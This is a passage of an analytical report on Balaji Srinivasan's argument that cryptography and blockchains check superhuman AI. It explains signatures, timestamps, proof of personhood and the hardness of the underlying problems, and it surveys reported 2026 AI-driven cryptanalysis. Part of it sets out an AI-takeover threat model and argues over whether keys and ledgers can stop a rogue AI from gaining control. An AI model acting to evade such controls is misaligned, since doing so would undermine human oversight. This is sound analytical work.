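# Balaji Srinivasan and crypto-industry advocates on cryptography as a check on superhuman AI

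## The argument and the cryptography it rests on

Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping information secret and proving who approved it. It protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates, and cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin could not exist without it. Since 2023 the investor Balaji Srinivasan has argued that it also limits artificial intelligence. On this view, AI makes text, pictures and voices easy to fake, but it cannot solve certain mathematical problems and so cannot defeat the protection they give to records and machines. Srinivasan and other advocates use "crypto" to mean three things together: cryptocurrencies, the blockchains that record them and the underlying cryptography. In this report, "cryptography" means only the mathematics.

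Srinivasan co-founded the genetic testing company Counsyl, taught statistics at Stanford and was a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In The Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, the host Nathan Labenz says Srinivasan also sold Earn.com, a paid-email start-up, to the crypto exchange Coinbase and became Coinbase's chief technology officer. The investors Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal, and Chris Dixon, who runs a16z's crypto funds, make a related political argument that blockchains can offset AI's tendency to concentrate power.

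All of these advocates have money or careers in crypto. Srinivasan advises Chainlink Labs, which builds services that feed outside data to blockchains, according to Chainlink Today's *Balaji Srinivasan Explains How Crypto Can Combat AI Generated Misinformation*. Thiel has invested in crypto through his firm Founders Fund. a16z acts "in its own financial interest" when it invests in tokens, according to the disclosure under its *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification* (2026). These interests help explain why the advocates make the argument, but they don't affect whether it is true.

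### How Alice pays Bob

Suppose Alice wants to pay Bob five coins. She writes the message "Alice pays Bob 5 coins", and her wallet (the program that manages her keys) carries out the remaining steps.

The wallet first runs the message through a hash function, which turns any data, whether a word or a feature film, into a short string of fixed length. Bitcoin uses SHA-256, whose output is always 256 bits. The same message always gives the same string, and changing the 5 to a 50 gives a string that looks unrelated. Computing the hash takes a tiny fraction of a second. Cryptographers believe that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to a message that produces it, or find two messages that share one, so the wallet can use the hash to identify the message.

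Alice also has two linked numbers, a private key *d* and a public key *Q*. Her wallet picked *d* at random from about 2^256 possibilities, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, and keeps it secret. In ECDSA, the scheme that protects most Bitcoin and Ethereum funds, the wallet computes *Q* = *dG* by adding together *d* copies of a fixed point *G* on a curve, using the curve's own rule for addition. Repeated doubling makes this quick even when *d* is enormous. Recovering *d* from *Q* is hard, and the security of Alice's money depends on it remaining so.

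To sign, the wallet takes the hash of the message as a number *z*, picks a fresh random number *k*, and computes two values. One is *r*, the horizontal coordinate of the point *kG*. The other is

*s* = (*z* + *rd*) / *k*,

in a clock-like arithmetic where division always comes out exactly. The pair (*r*, *s*) is the digital signature. Bob knows *z*, *r*, *s* and *Q*, but neither *d* nor *k*. He can still check the signature, because rearranging the formula gives

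*kG* = (*z*/*s*)*G* + (*r*/*s*)*Q*,

and he has everything on the right-hand side. If the point he computes has *r* as its horizontal coordinate, the signature is valid. The private key never leaves Alice's wallet. If someone changes the 5 to a 50 on the way, *z* changes and the check fails, and for the same reason nobody can cut Alice's signature off this payment and paste it onto another.

Nothing so far stops Alice from signing the same five coins over to Carol as well. A blockchain prevents this with a ledger, copied across many computers, that settles which payment came first. The computers gather payments into blocks, and each block contains the hash of the one before. Altering an old payment changes its block's hash and breaks the link to the next block, so every later block has to be rebuilt too. In Bitcoin, adding a block means trying numbers until the block's hash falls below a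 threshold, which uses a lot of electricity. To rewrite last week's payment, someone would have to redo all the work since then, faster than the rest of the network adds to it. Ethereum instead requires deposits from those who approve blocks, and they lose money if they approve conflicting versions of the ledger.

To steal Alice's coins, a thief therefore has to get her private key, trick her into signing, find a flaw in the software, break the mathematics or overpower the network. Srinivasan's argument is mostly about how hard it would be to break the mathematics.

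### From a 2023 talk to the 2026 version

The slogan "AI Makes Everything Easy to Fake – Crypto Makes it Hard Again" was the title of a 2023 talk at SmartCon, Chainlink's conference. In *Eight Use Cases Interpreting How Crypto Rebuilds Trust in the AI Era*, Srinivasan (2023) used an AI-generated photograph of Donald Trump under arrest as an example. News outlets were advising readers to spot fakes by counting fingers, but Srinivasan expected AI to get fingers right soon. He thought the lasting fix was for whoever publishes a picture to sign it with a key tied to a public name, such as one in the Ethereum Name Service, which links readable names to Ethereum addresses. He granted that people can sign AI-made pictures too, in which case the signature shows only where the picture came from.

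In the same talk, Srinivasan extended the idea to captchas, the puzzles websites use to block bots. A site could instead ask each visitor for a small payment or deposit. Bots could still get in, as he conceded in remarks that Chainlink Today quoted, but spam would become expensive.

By his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, which he dated 11 December 2023, Srinivasan had extended the argument to superintelligence. He described mathematics as a kind of cage. He argued that an AI cannot forecast chaotic systems far ahead, forge a digital signature "unless it can break certain math", or "mint more Bitcoin". Some of these limits would fail, he said, if somebody proved that P equals NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

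In the same interview, he argued that crypto wallets had overcome a practical obstacle. Cryptographers had known for decades what they could do if everyone had a private key that was safe and always at hand, but ordinary people would not look after their keys. Wallets changed that because someone who loses a wallet key loses money. With so many people holding keys, he argued, they could sign what they make and record it on a blockchain, which over time would build up a stock of facts that an AI cannot fake.

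Srinivasan later expressed much the same idea in different words. In *Decentralized AI*, presented at a conference in Singapore, Srinivasan (2024) described AI as probabilistic and abundant, and crypto as deterministic and scarce. A language model may answer the same question differently on different days, but Bob's check in the example above gives the same yes or no every time. On 16 December 2024 he posted on X that "AI makes everything easy to fake and crypto makes it hard again" (reproduced by Benzinga). The post was about prestige. AI had come out of universities and big companies and crypto out of anonymous message boards, and Srinivasan thought their standing might converge.

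In June 2025 Srinivasan published eight short thoughts on AI, which Marginal Revolution reprinted as *Balaji on AI*. One of them sums up the argument as "crypto is roughly what AI can't do". He wrote that AI can get past captchas and solve some equations, but cannot fake an on-chain balance or solve cryptographic equations. He later expanded the list to ten in an essay on his own site, *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*. "Polytheistic" is his term for a world with many strong AI systems rather than a single dominant one. The essay links to a July 2025 a16z podcast, *How AI Will Change Politics, War, and Money*, in which he discussed the list with Martin Casado and Erik Torenberg, two of the firm's partners.

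The essay also has a stronger version of the line, which a16z used for a clip it posted on 28 November 2025: "AI makes everything fake, and crypto makes it real again". Calling something "real" is a claim about the world, and it is harder to establish than the older wording's claim that something is "hard to fake". U.Today's *Crypto vs AI* reports that Srinivasan's example in the clip was the hack of the crypto exchange FTX during its collapse in 2022. An AI search engine relies on news reports for much of its answer about what happened, but anyone can look up the transfers on-chain.

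In 2026 the emphasis shifted to verification. In April Srinivasan discussed with a16z why AI makes things easier to create but harder to verify. Two weeks later, a16z's *Prove Correct, Not Just Go Direct* (2026) discussed how on-chain data and new kinds of proof might help in journalism, hiring and other fields where fakes erode trust.

In a conference talk on 17 June, *Personal, Private, Programmable*, Srinivasan (2026) predicted that AI will hack nearly everything in the cloud that it can hack, and that blockchains will suffer first because they are public and hold a lot of money. He expected "a whole wave of crypto hacks", after which the surviving chains would be the most trustworthy public systems left. He thus conceded that AI will break a lot of crypto software, and his argument relies on people repairing it, whereas the 2023 argument about the cage relied on mathematics that AI could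 not break at all.

### Four constraints, and what has happened to them

Srinivasan ends the 2025 essay with a summary, headed "Today's AI is Constrained AI", that lists four constraints. The economic one is that every request to a model costs money and many models compete. The mathematical one is that AI "(provably)" cannot solve chaotic, turbulent or cryptographic equations. The practical one, he says, is that people have to prompt AI and check its work, because it handles only the middle of a task. The physical one is that it depends on humans to observe the world and type in what they see.

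Srinivasan wrote in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* that these limits may fall if someone manages to combine the probabilistic, intuitive style of current AI with the strict logic that computers have always been good at. The June version, in Marginal Revolution, has a different caveat, that everything could change once AI that prompts, checks and copies itself starts operating in the physical world.

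The practical and physical constraints described AI as it was in 2025 and are now dated. In 2023, Srinivasan said on The Cognitive Revolution that a human was always typing something in. Labenz replied that an agent is little more than a model running in a loop with a goal, and that the quality of the models was holding agents back. In late 2026, models do work as agents, alone or in large teams, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The worry has shifted to agents that do too much, and Roberts (2026), in *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'*, suggests blockchains as a remedy for rogue ones. The economic constraint depends on prices and competition, both of which can change quickly.

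That leaves the mathematical constraint, which combines two quite different things. In a chaotic system a small measurement error *δ* grows roughly like *δe*^(*λt*), where *λ* measures how chaotic the system is. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerance *Δ*, at time

*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*).

Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only a fixed amount to *T*, about 6.9/*λ*, and the same logarithmic limit applies to a cleverer forecaster. But chaos limits humans as much as machines, so by itself it protects nobody. A private key is different because its holder can do something that no one else can, so only the cryptographic half of the constraint supports a case for crypto. Even there, the word "provably" is doubtful, since the schemes in use rest on hardness assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that no feasible algorithm solves a certain problem.

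### Three claims in one slogan

Srinivasan's statements conflate three claims, about authenticity, hardness and control. The hardness claim could be true even if the other two are false, because people might still believe fakes and an AI might get its way without forging a signature. But the claims about authenticity and control both depend on hardness, so each would lose a premise if AI could break every signature scheme.

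The authenticity claim is that cryptography lets people tell real from fake.

- AI can produce text, images and voices so convincing that examining them no longer shows whether they are genuine.
- A signature shows that the holder of a certain private key approved a certain piece of data, and a blockchain entry shows roughly when the data already existed.
- People and organisations will sign what they publish, and others will know whose key is whose and check.
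- So people can tell real from fake by checking signatures and on-chain records.

The hardness claim is that AI cannot solve cryptographic problems. Srinivasan often supports it by calling AI probabilistic, but that would cover only systems that guess from patterns, and an AI can also write a program and run it. A version that covers any AI, however it works, goes like this:

- To forge Alice's signature without her key, or to reverse a hash, an attacker has to solve a certain mathematical problem.
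- No feasible algorithm solves that problem.
- An AI, however intelligent, can only run algorithms on physical computers.
- So no AI can forge the signature or reverse the hash.

The control claim is that keys and blockchains keep control and power dispersed.

- An AI that wants to take over has to act through machines, money or people.
- Private keys decide who can command the machines and spend the money, and many different parties hold those keys.
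- Blockchains enforce rules about ownership that no single party can rewrite.
- So no single AI, and no company or government that owns one, can gain control of everything.

Dixon reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite premise. In Conversations with Tyler's *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet*, he expects AI, if left unchecked, to favor companies that already have large amounts of data and capital, and he sees blockchains as a way to counter this. Srinivasan thinks AI is already spreading power out, because many companies build strong models and small teams can do a lot with them.

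## What signatures and blockchains prove about what is real

The authenticity claim is about how hard it is to fake something compared with checking it. Faking a convincing news photograph once took a retoucher hours and now takes an image model seconds, but a reader who wants to know whether the scene happened still has to find a witness or a second picture. By contrast, a computer can check a cryptographic signature in about a millisecond, and nobody knows a feasible way to forge one.

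Srinivasan's "facts that an AI can't fake" are narrower than the phrase suggests. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said they show that whoever holds a certain private key "asserted that this object existed at this time".

Some people in crypto doubt that fakes have done much harm so far. In *Vitalik on the return of Ethereum* (2025), an episode of The Network State Podcast, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin told Srinivasan that he had expected election deepfakes to be "a total nothing burger", and that he had been right. Perhaps people already judge a political video by who posted it. If so, signatures would make that habit more reliable, which is useful but a smaller change than making things "real again".

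### A photograph, step by step

Suppose Maya, a photographer, takes a picture of a flooded bridge and wants to show later that nobody has altered it.

1. Her software runs the file through SHA-256 and gets a hash, *h*.
2. It signs *h* with her private key, which gives a signature, *σ*.
3. It hashes the two together into one value, *L* = *H*(*h*, *σ*), so that the timestamp will cover the signature as well as the picture.
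4. A timestamping service collects many such values and hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. The service writes only the root into a Bitcoin transaction.
5. Maya keeps the picture, the signature and the neighbouring hashes that lead from *L* up to the root.

For *n* files, the path to the root has about log₂ *n* hashes. The Bitcoin developer Peter Todd used this method to stamp 750 million files from the Internet Archive, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*. In a single tree of that size, a path has 30 hashes and takes up less than a kilobyte. His service, OpenTimestamps, is free because, as Todd explains, one transaction can carry an unlimited number of timestamps.

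An editor who receives the picture recomputes *h*, checks *σ* against Maya's public key, follows the path to the root and finds the root in a Bitcoin block. If everything matches, someone with access to Maya's key committed to exactly this file by about the time on the block, which Bitcoin's rules allow to be off by an hour or two.

A valid signature and timestamp don't prove that the bridge flooded, that a human took the picture, or that nobody had stolen Maya's key. A timestamp gives only the latest date the file could have been created, so someone could still pass off a picture of a 2019 flood as this week's. Maya's signature doesn't show that she took the picture, since anyone who copies a file can sign it with their own key. The editor also needs some other way to learn that the key is Maya's.

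Suppose Tom uses an image model to generate a picture of a flooded bridge and puts it through the same five steps. SHA-256 can hash any file, and Tom can sign any file with his key, so every check passes and his record looks as valid as Maya's. If a social network compresses Maya's photograph, its hash changes and the copy fails the check even though the photograph is real. Tom's record can then look more valid than hers, because his original file still passes.

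### Faking years in advance

Srinivasan anticipated this objection. In the "Microhistory and Macrohistory" chapter of his 2022 book *The Network State*, he imagines someone who has the famous photograph of Stalin with his associates and expects the state to doctor it. He concedes that putting the photograph's hash on-chain would not prove it real, but says it would show that any faking happened years before the airbrushed version came out. He suggests that no one would be likely to fake something so specific that far in advance.

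That argument is good against a forger who has to guess the future, but an image model lets him cover many futures at once. Suppose twenty yes-or-no questions determine how a political scandal will turn out, giving 2^20, or about a million, possible stories. The forger generates a picture for each, puts them all in one Merkle tree and pays for one transaction. At a tenth of a cent per picture, the set costs about $1,000. Years later he publishes the one that matches what happened, with its path of twenty hashes, and deletes the rest. Readers could insist on signers who disclose everything they stamp, but then they are relying on the signer's reputation again.

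Timestamps are more useful for authenticating old material. *Timestamping through the Singularity* proposes timestamping two online collections, with about 90 million journal articles and 7 million books, to prove that they existed by that date. Someone in 2040 could then rule out any forgery that needed later technology, without trusting whoever did the timestamping. A timestamp added to a picture today is much weaker evidence that the picture is real, because today's image models could have made it.

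### What a blockchain cannot see

Maya's flood is an example of what blockchain developers call the oracle problem. The computers that maintain a blockchain can recompute anything that follows from earlier entries, but they can't observe the outside world. A separate source, called an oracle, has to supply data such as the rainfall, the election result or the share price, and the computers can check only that the right key signed it. If a hospital clerk mistypes a patient's blood type, the hospital's signature is still valid and the ledger stores the mistake permanently.

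Oracle services often ask several reporters and take the median. With 21 reporters, at least 11 have to collude to push the median outside the range of the honest reports. This works fairly well for share prices, which many people observe independently. It does little for a photograph with one witness, or when all 21 reporters copy the same mistaken news story. Elias also argues in *What Blockchain Oracles Do Not See* that the public will never have the technical knowledge to tell a secure oracle from a corrupted one, and that powerful people will try harder to corrupt oracles as on-chain records become more important. He is probably right about the incentive, though it applies to newspapers and statistics offices too.

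A Bitcoin balance needs no oracle because it is calculated entirely from the ledger. It is the sum of the coins that earlier entries sent to an address, minus the coins spent from it, and any computer with a copy of the ledger can redo the calculation. A token that stands for something outside the ledger does need an oracle. Anyone can check on-chain who holds a million digital dollars, but not whether the issuer has a million dollars in the bank.

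Blockchain records establish only some of the facts in Srinivasan's FTX example. Within about a day of the exchange's bankruptcy filing on 11 November 2022, hundreds of millions of dollars in crypto left its wallets. Anyone can look up the amounts, times and addresses, but the blockchain doesn't record who controls each address. The Bahamian securities regulator ordered some of that weekend's transfers, and a seizure looks much like a theft on the blockchain.

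FTX collapsed because it had let its sister firm use customers' deposits, not because of the hack. It tracked what it owed customers in its own database. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later published his own record of the balance sheet of FTX US, the American branch, and claimed that it had about $350 million in cash beyond what it owed customers. White goes through his post sceptically in *Annotated*. Nobody can settle such a dispute from on-chain transfers, because neither the cash nor the debts were on-chain.

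Juels and Prasad (2023) nonetheless think that blockchain tools could make finance more transparent, and they blame grifters for obscuring this potential. The Network State mentions one such tool, proof of solvency. In a common version, an exchange puts its customers' balances in a Merkle tree, each customer checks that the tree includes theirs, and everyone compares the total with the coins the exchange controls. That would have made the shortfall at FTX harder to hide, although an exchange can still pass by borrowing coins for the day of the check.

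### Whether any of this needs a blockchain

Much of Maya's protection comes from her signature, which works without a blockchain. A newspaper can publish its public key on its website and sign every picture, much as software companies sign updates. But a signature alone doesn't prove when the picture was signed, because the signer can write any date she likes.

A timestamping authority can supply one by adding the time to a hash it receives and signing both. Internet engineers standardised the procedure in 2001, and EU law presumes that timestamps from approved providers are accurate. But Maya has to trust the authority not to backdate anything. In 1991, the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta found a way to reduce the need for that trust by using hashes to link each timestamp to earlier ones. Their company, Surety, later printed a summary hash every week in the New York Times,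 so it could not have backdated a document without altering old copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world. Bitcoin's design drew on their work.

DSHR's Blog (2025) describes LOCKSS (Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe), a decentralised system for libraries that the blog's author designed with Stanford students five years before Bitcoin appeared. Many libraries keep copies of the same web journals, which makes it extremely hard for even a powerful adversary to change or delete an article unnoticed. LOCKSS also preserves the articles themselves, whereas a hash stored on Bitcoin can't be used to recover a lost photograph.

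The advocates reply that these systems depend on particular institutions staying honest and in business. Srinivasan argues in *The Network State* that social media companies and academic publishers delete inconvenient material under pressure. But he thinks nobody can feasibly rewrite an old Bitcoin entry, barring exceptions such as a breakthrough in mathematics or an attacker who controls most of the network's computing power. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026) proposes a format for Bitcoin timestamps that anyone with the chain's data can check without contacting the service that issued them.

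This reply is strongest when the keeper of a record may want to change it. The Internet Archive, for example, cannot alter its own timestamped files without leaving evidence. For most press photographs, though, people argue about what the picture shows and seldom about whether a timestamping company lied, so an ordinary timestamp from such a company would be enough.

A large enough group can also agree to change a ledger's rules. In 2016 a hacker drained millions of dollars from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, and most of the network adopted new rules that returned the money. Elias notes that five years later people still disagreed about whether this was a rollback or something milder, even though all the relevant data was on-chain.

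### Cameras that sign

The media and technology industries have mostly chosen a standard that doesn't use a blockchain. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded a coalition called C2PA in 2021 to develop it. The camera or editing program attaches a signed record to the file, containing a hash of the image, a list of edits and a certificate that links the signing key to a company. Leica released the first camera with C2PA in 2023, Google built it into its Pixel 10 phones in 2025, and OpenAI attaches C2PA records to images from its models. AI companies can therefore label the images they generate, but a dishonest company can leave the label off.

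Systems for labelling and signing media have failed in ordinary ways. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a labelled AI video to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was not real. A month earlier, Nikon had revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a user found that the multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture the camera had never taken. A forger may not need a bug, since he can use a signing camera to photograph a fake image on a good screen. A blockchain would not have helped in any of these cases, and it would have preserved the bad signatures along with the good ones.

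### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A signature does not show that the signer is human, either, because a program can hold a private key. One speaker on web3 with a16z crypto's *Trends for 2025* described generating an AI's keys inside sealed hardware, so that even the person running the computer does not control them. Proof of personhood is a credential meant to show that an account belongs to one distinct human. On the same show, Eddy Lazzarin of a16z crypto argued that people who fake voices, footage and phone numbers will also have to work through some kind of ID system.

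The best-known attempt is World, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded and a16z has funded. The a16z Show describes it as infrastructure for telling humans from AI agents online. A new user looks into the Orb, a ball-shaped camera that turns the pattern of each iris into a string of bits. World compares each string with all those it has. Two scans of the same eye differ in relatively few bits, while scans of different eyes differ in nearly half, so a close match means the person has enrolled before.

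Accidental matches become a problem as the system grows. If two strangers match with probability *p*, a newcomer will have about *Np* false matches on average among *N* people. If *p* is one in a billion, that is 0.02 false matches among 20 million people but 8 among the whole world's population, which would lock out nearly every newcomer. Using both eyes makes *p* much smaller.

The user's phone then holds a secret number, and World adds a matching public entry to a list. To log in to a site, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the secret behind some entry, without revealing which one. It also sends *H*(secret, site). This value stays the same at one site, so the user cannot open a second account there, but it differs between sites, so sites cannot use it to track her. At the end of 2025 World had scanned fewer than 20 million people, against a goal of a billion, which is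 too few for most websites to require this proof.

The credential shows that a distinct human once stood in front of an Orb, but that person may since have sold or rented the credential. By 2023 people in China were buying credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya for about $30 or less. World responds that its app can compare the user's face with a picture from enrolment, and that buying a credential is risky because the seller can reclaim it at an Orb. Even without these defences, 10,000 fake accounts would cost $300,000 at $30 each. Srinivasan wanted websites to achieve much the same effect by charging visitors a small deposit.

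Biometrics raise a separate privacy concern because nobody can replace an iris after a leak. Spain and Hong Kong ordered World to stop scanning in 2024, and Brazil barred it from paying people for scans in 2025. World says that the Orb deletes its images after processing and that separate organisations hold encrypted fragments of the iris data. That addresses part of the privacy concern but not the oracle problem, because whoever controls the Orbs could still enrol people who do not exist, and the fake entries on the list would look like real ones.

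A person can also enrol honestly and then let an AI use the account, which an iris scan cannot prevent. Defenders reply that a limit of one account per person still stops a single operator from running a million, and that sites could openly admit AI agents if each were tied to a verified human. That limit may be enough for an online vote or a free trial, but people on a dating site also want to know who is typing.

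## Whether AI can break the mathematics

The word "provably" in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* is wrong for the cryptography that blockchains use. Nobody has proved that AI can't break it, and such a proof would also settle one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

### What mathematicians have proved

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. SHA-256 appears to be one, and so does the step that turns Alice's private key *d* into her public key *Q* = *dG*. But if P equals NP, no one-way function exists, because every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find. A thief could then quickly test whether any private key starting with the bit 0 gives Alice's public key, since such a key is easy to check. He could repeat this for each remaining bit and have the whole key after 256 tests. Proving that one-way functions exist would therefore also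 prove that P differs from NP, which is still an open question.

Even a proof that P differs from NP would show only that some problems have some hard cases, while Alice needs a problem that is hard for almost every key her wallet might pick. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) describes five possible worlds that the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo set out in 1995. In three of them, useful cryptography is impossible. In the fourth, Minicrypt, one-way functions exist, so hashes and signatures work, but two strangers cannot agree on a secret over a public channel. In the fifth, Cryptomania, they can. Most experts think we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania, but they have no proof.

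Keith Adams of the investment firm Pebblebed thinks computationally hard problems are the best basis for limits on AI. In the firm's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he argues that nobody can prove anything about what a superintelligence could do, because "intelligence" has no mathematical definition. Complexity theory classifies problems by the best possible method of solving them, so its results apply to any solver, however clever. Adams suggests that people who worry about AI should put hard problems in its way, as cryptographers do with attackers. He grants that P versus NP is unresolved.

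One of his examples is packing a bag with the most valuable items it can carry, which is as hard in general as any problem in NP. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built an encryption scheme on a version of this problem, and four years later Adi Shamir broke it, because the cases the scheme produced were easy. Adams is right that cleverness alone doesn't make a hard problem easy. But someone who builds a barrier has to know that the cases it uses are hard, and the main evidence for that is that many people have tried and failed to solve them.

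One kind of encryption does have a proof. In the one-time pad, Alice and Bob secretly share a random string of bits *k* that is as long as the message *m*. Alice flips each bit of the message where *k* has a 1 and sends the result, *c*. An eavesdropper who sees *c* can find a key that turns it into any message of that length, and all those keys are equally likely. In symbols,

Pr(*m* | *c*) = Pr(*m*),

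so she learns nothing about the content, even with unlimited computing power. The mathematician Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949. But Alice and Bob need a fresh bit of key for every bit they send, and they have to exchange it in private beforehand. The pad also can't replace Alice's public key, which everyone can see and which only one private key fits. Anyone with unlimited time could try them all.

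Chaos limits prediction for a different reason, because small measurement errors soon swamp the forecast. A forecaster lacks information, whereas a thief who has Alice's public key has all the information he needs but lacks a fast way to use it. AI might find a fast algorithm for the thief, but it can't supply measurements that nobody took. AI Frontiers reports that an unreleased OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That doesn't make turbulent weather predictable, but it does make the equations of turbulence a poor example of what AI can't solve.

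### Guessing and checking

Srinivasan's other reason is that AI is probabilistic while crypto is deterministic. A language model that guessed at Alice's private key would fail, because each guess has about a 1 in 2^256 chance of being right. But a model that can run programs can search for a better algorithm than guessing. Even if only one in a thousand of its ideas is good, it can test them all and discard the rest.

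Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Several copies of a model called Claude Mythos Preview worked together to attack a signature scheme, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. They then wrote code that carried out the attack. Srinivasan's essay treats combining intuition with strict logic as an open research problem, but a model with a computer can already do this in a usable way.

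AI Frontiers argues that code-breaking also suits the way companies train AI. An attack either recovers the key or it doesn't, so the training program can score each attempt automatically. Companies can also weaken a scheme until a model can break it and then gradually raise the difficulty.

### What it costs to find a key

The best known general attack on Alice's key uses chance too. The thief picks random numbers *a* and *b*, computes the point *aG* + *bQ*, and repeats. The curve has about 2^256 points, so after roughly 2^128 tries he can expect two different pairs to give the same point. (In the same way, a room of 23 people probably contains two with the same birthday.) Since *Q* = *dG*, he then knows that *a*₁ + *b*₁*d* = *a*₂ + *b*₂*d*, and can solve for the private key:

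*d* = (*a*₁ − *a*₂) / (*b*₂ − *b*₁).

A refinement called Pollard's rho does this with very little memory. ecdlp.live's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?* lists it as needing 2^128 operations for Bitcoin's curve and 2^80 for an older 160-bit curve.

Suppose the thief can take 10^18 steps a second. That is generous, because the fastest supercomputers do about that many simple calculations a second and each step needs many of them. Taking 2^128 steps would still require about 10^13 years, hundreds of times the age of the universe, and a computer a million times faster would need ten million years. But if someone found a method that took only 2^80 steps on Bitcoin's curve, the original computer would finish in two weeks. Alice is protected because nobody has found a better algorithm. The argument that an AI can only run algorithms on physical computers is correct, but it doesn't rule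 out a faster algorithm.

In 1994, Peter Shor found a much better algorithm for quantum computers. The point *aG* + *bQ* stays the same if *a* falls by *d* and *b* rises by 1, so its values repeat in a pattern that reveals the private key, *d*. A large quantum computer could find the pattern in a number of steps that grows only modestly with the length of the key.

Nobody has built a quantum computer that can break Bitcoin's cryptography, but estimates of the size it needs have fallen. In spring 2026, Google estimated that it would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) running for minutes, according to Stone's *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (2026). More recently, *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 20,000 qubits of a different type could break Bitcoin's 256-bit curve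 in 26 days. The largest key that anyone had publicly broken on quantum hardware by April had 15 bits, according to AAP's *Project Eleven Awards 1 BTC Q-Day Prize for Largest Quantum Attack* (2026).

### What AI found in 2026

The signature scheme in Anthropic's example was HAWK, a candidate for a US government standard meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK uses lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in regular grids with hundreds of dimensions. It had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours and at a cost of about $100,000, Claude found a symmetry in HAWK's grid that let an attacker search much faster. For a small test version, the number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

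Even with the attack, the full-size versions remained impractical to break, and HAWK's designers could have restored their strength by doubling the key size. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and the team withdrew it the day after Anthropic's announcement, according to The Hacker News (2026). No blockchain relied on HAWK, and the attack doesn't work against other lattice schemes or ECDSA.

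In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) was struck that Claude invented no fundamentally new mathematics but applied known tools more thoroughly than people had. This weakens the case for any scheme trusted mainly because experts have found no weakness in it, since few experts may have looked hard.

Claude made less progress against AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. On a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, it made an attack 200 to 800 times faster. An attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice.

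In October AI overturned a much broader belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether *n* yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the puzzle in the worst case grows exponentially with *n*. OpenAI published a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic published its own about six hours later. The new algorithms are still far too slow to show that P equals NP.

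ECDSA doesn't depend on that hypothesis, but within days researchers in Bochum, Germany, used the new methods against elliptic curves. For a curve of *b* bits, their algorithm takes expected time

2^*O*(*b* / (log *b*)^(1/4)),

as kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. This is an asymptotic result, meaning that it describes how the cost grows as keys get longer. The *O* hides a constant, and the improvement comes from a divisor that grows extremely slowly. With 256 bits and base-2 logarithms, the divisor is only about 1.7. If the hidden constant were 1, the attack would take about 2^152 steps, which is worse than the old method's 2^128.

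A later version from Zhejiang University prompted posts claiming that ECDSA had been broken. Kanno (2026), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, checked that paper and found that, for a 256-bit curve, one stage alone would take far more computation than Pollard's rho. These papers therefore don't put Alice's coins at risk. They do refute an assumption that many cryptographers had considered safe a month earlier, that attacks on ordinary elliptic curves must take exponential time.

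On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make keys shorter. Two US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, use these lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of experts, assessed the attack in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For a fixed number of structured components, the attack runs in *n*^*O*(log *n*) time, where *n* is the size of each component, which grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected.

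Both standards use *n* = 256, and putting that into *n*^(log *n*) gives only 2^64. But the formula leaves out constants in the exponent, which make a large difference. CIRG found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need much less computation, and even those are impractical.

Anthropic also told the panel that it had found no better classical attack (one that runs on ordinary computers) on any mainstream lattice scheme. Some of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Still, CIRG expects the quantum attack to improve soon, and Anthropic has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). Alice's current signatures don't use lattices, but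 lattice signatures are among the candidates to replace them.

### The dispute over ECDSA

On 7 October Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, warned that ECDSA might break "in the worst case in months not years". He defined a break as recovering a private key in about a week on existing hardware, such as a large cluster of AI chips. Torpey (2026), in *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'*, reports that Drake was responding to OpenAI's recent release of a large batch of new mathematical results, which included little cryptography. Drake suspected the US government of holding cryptographic results back.

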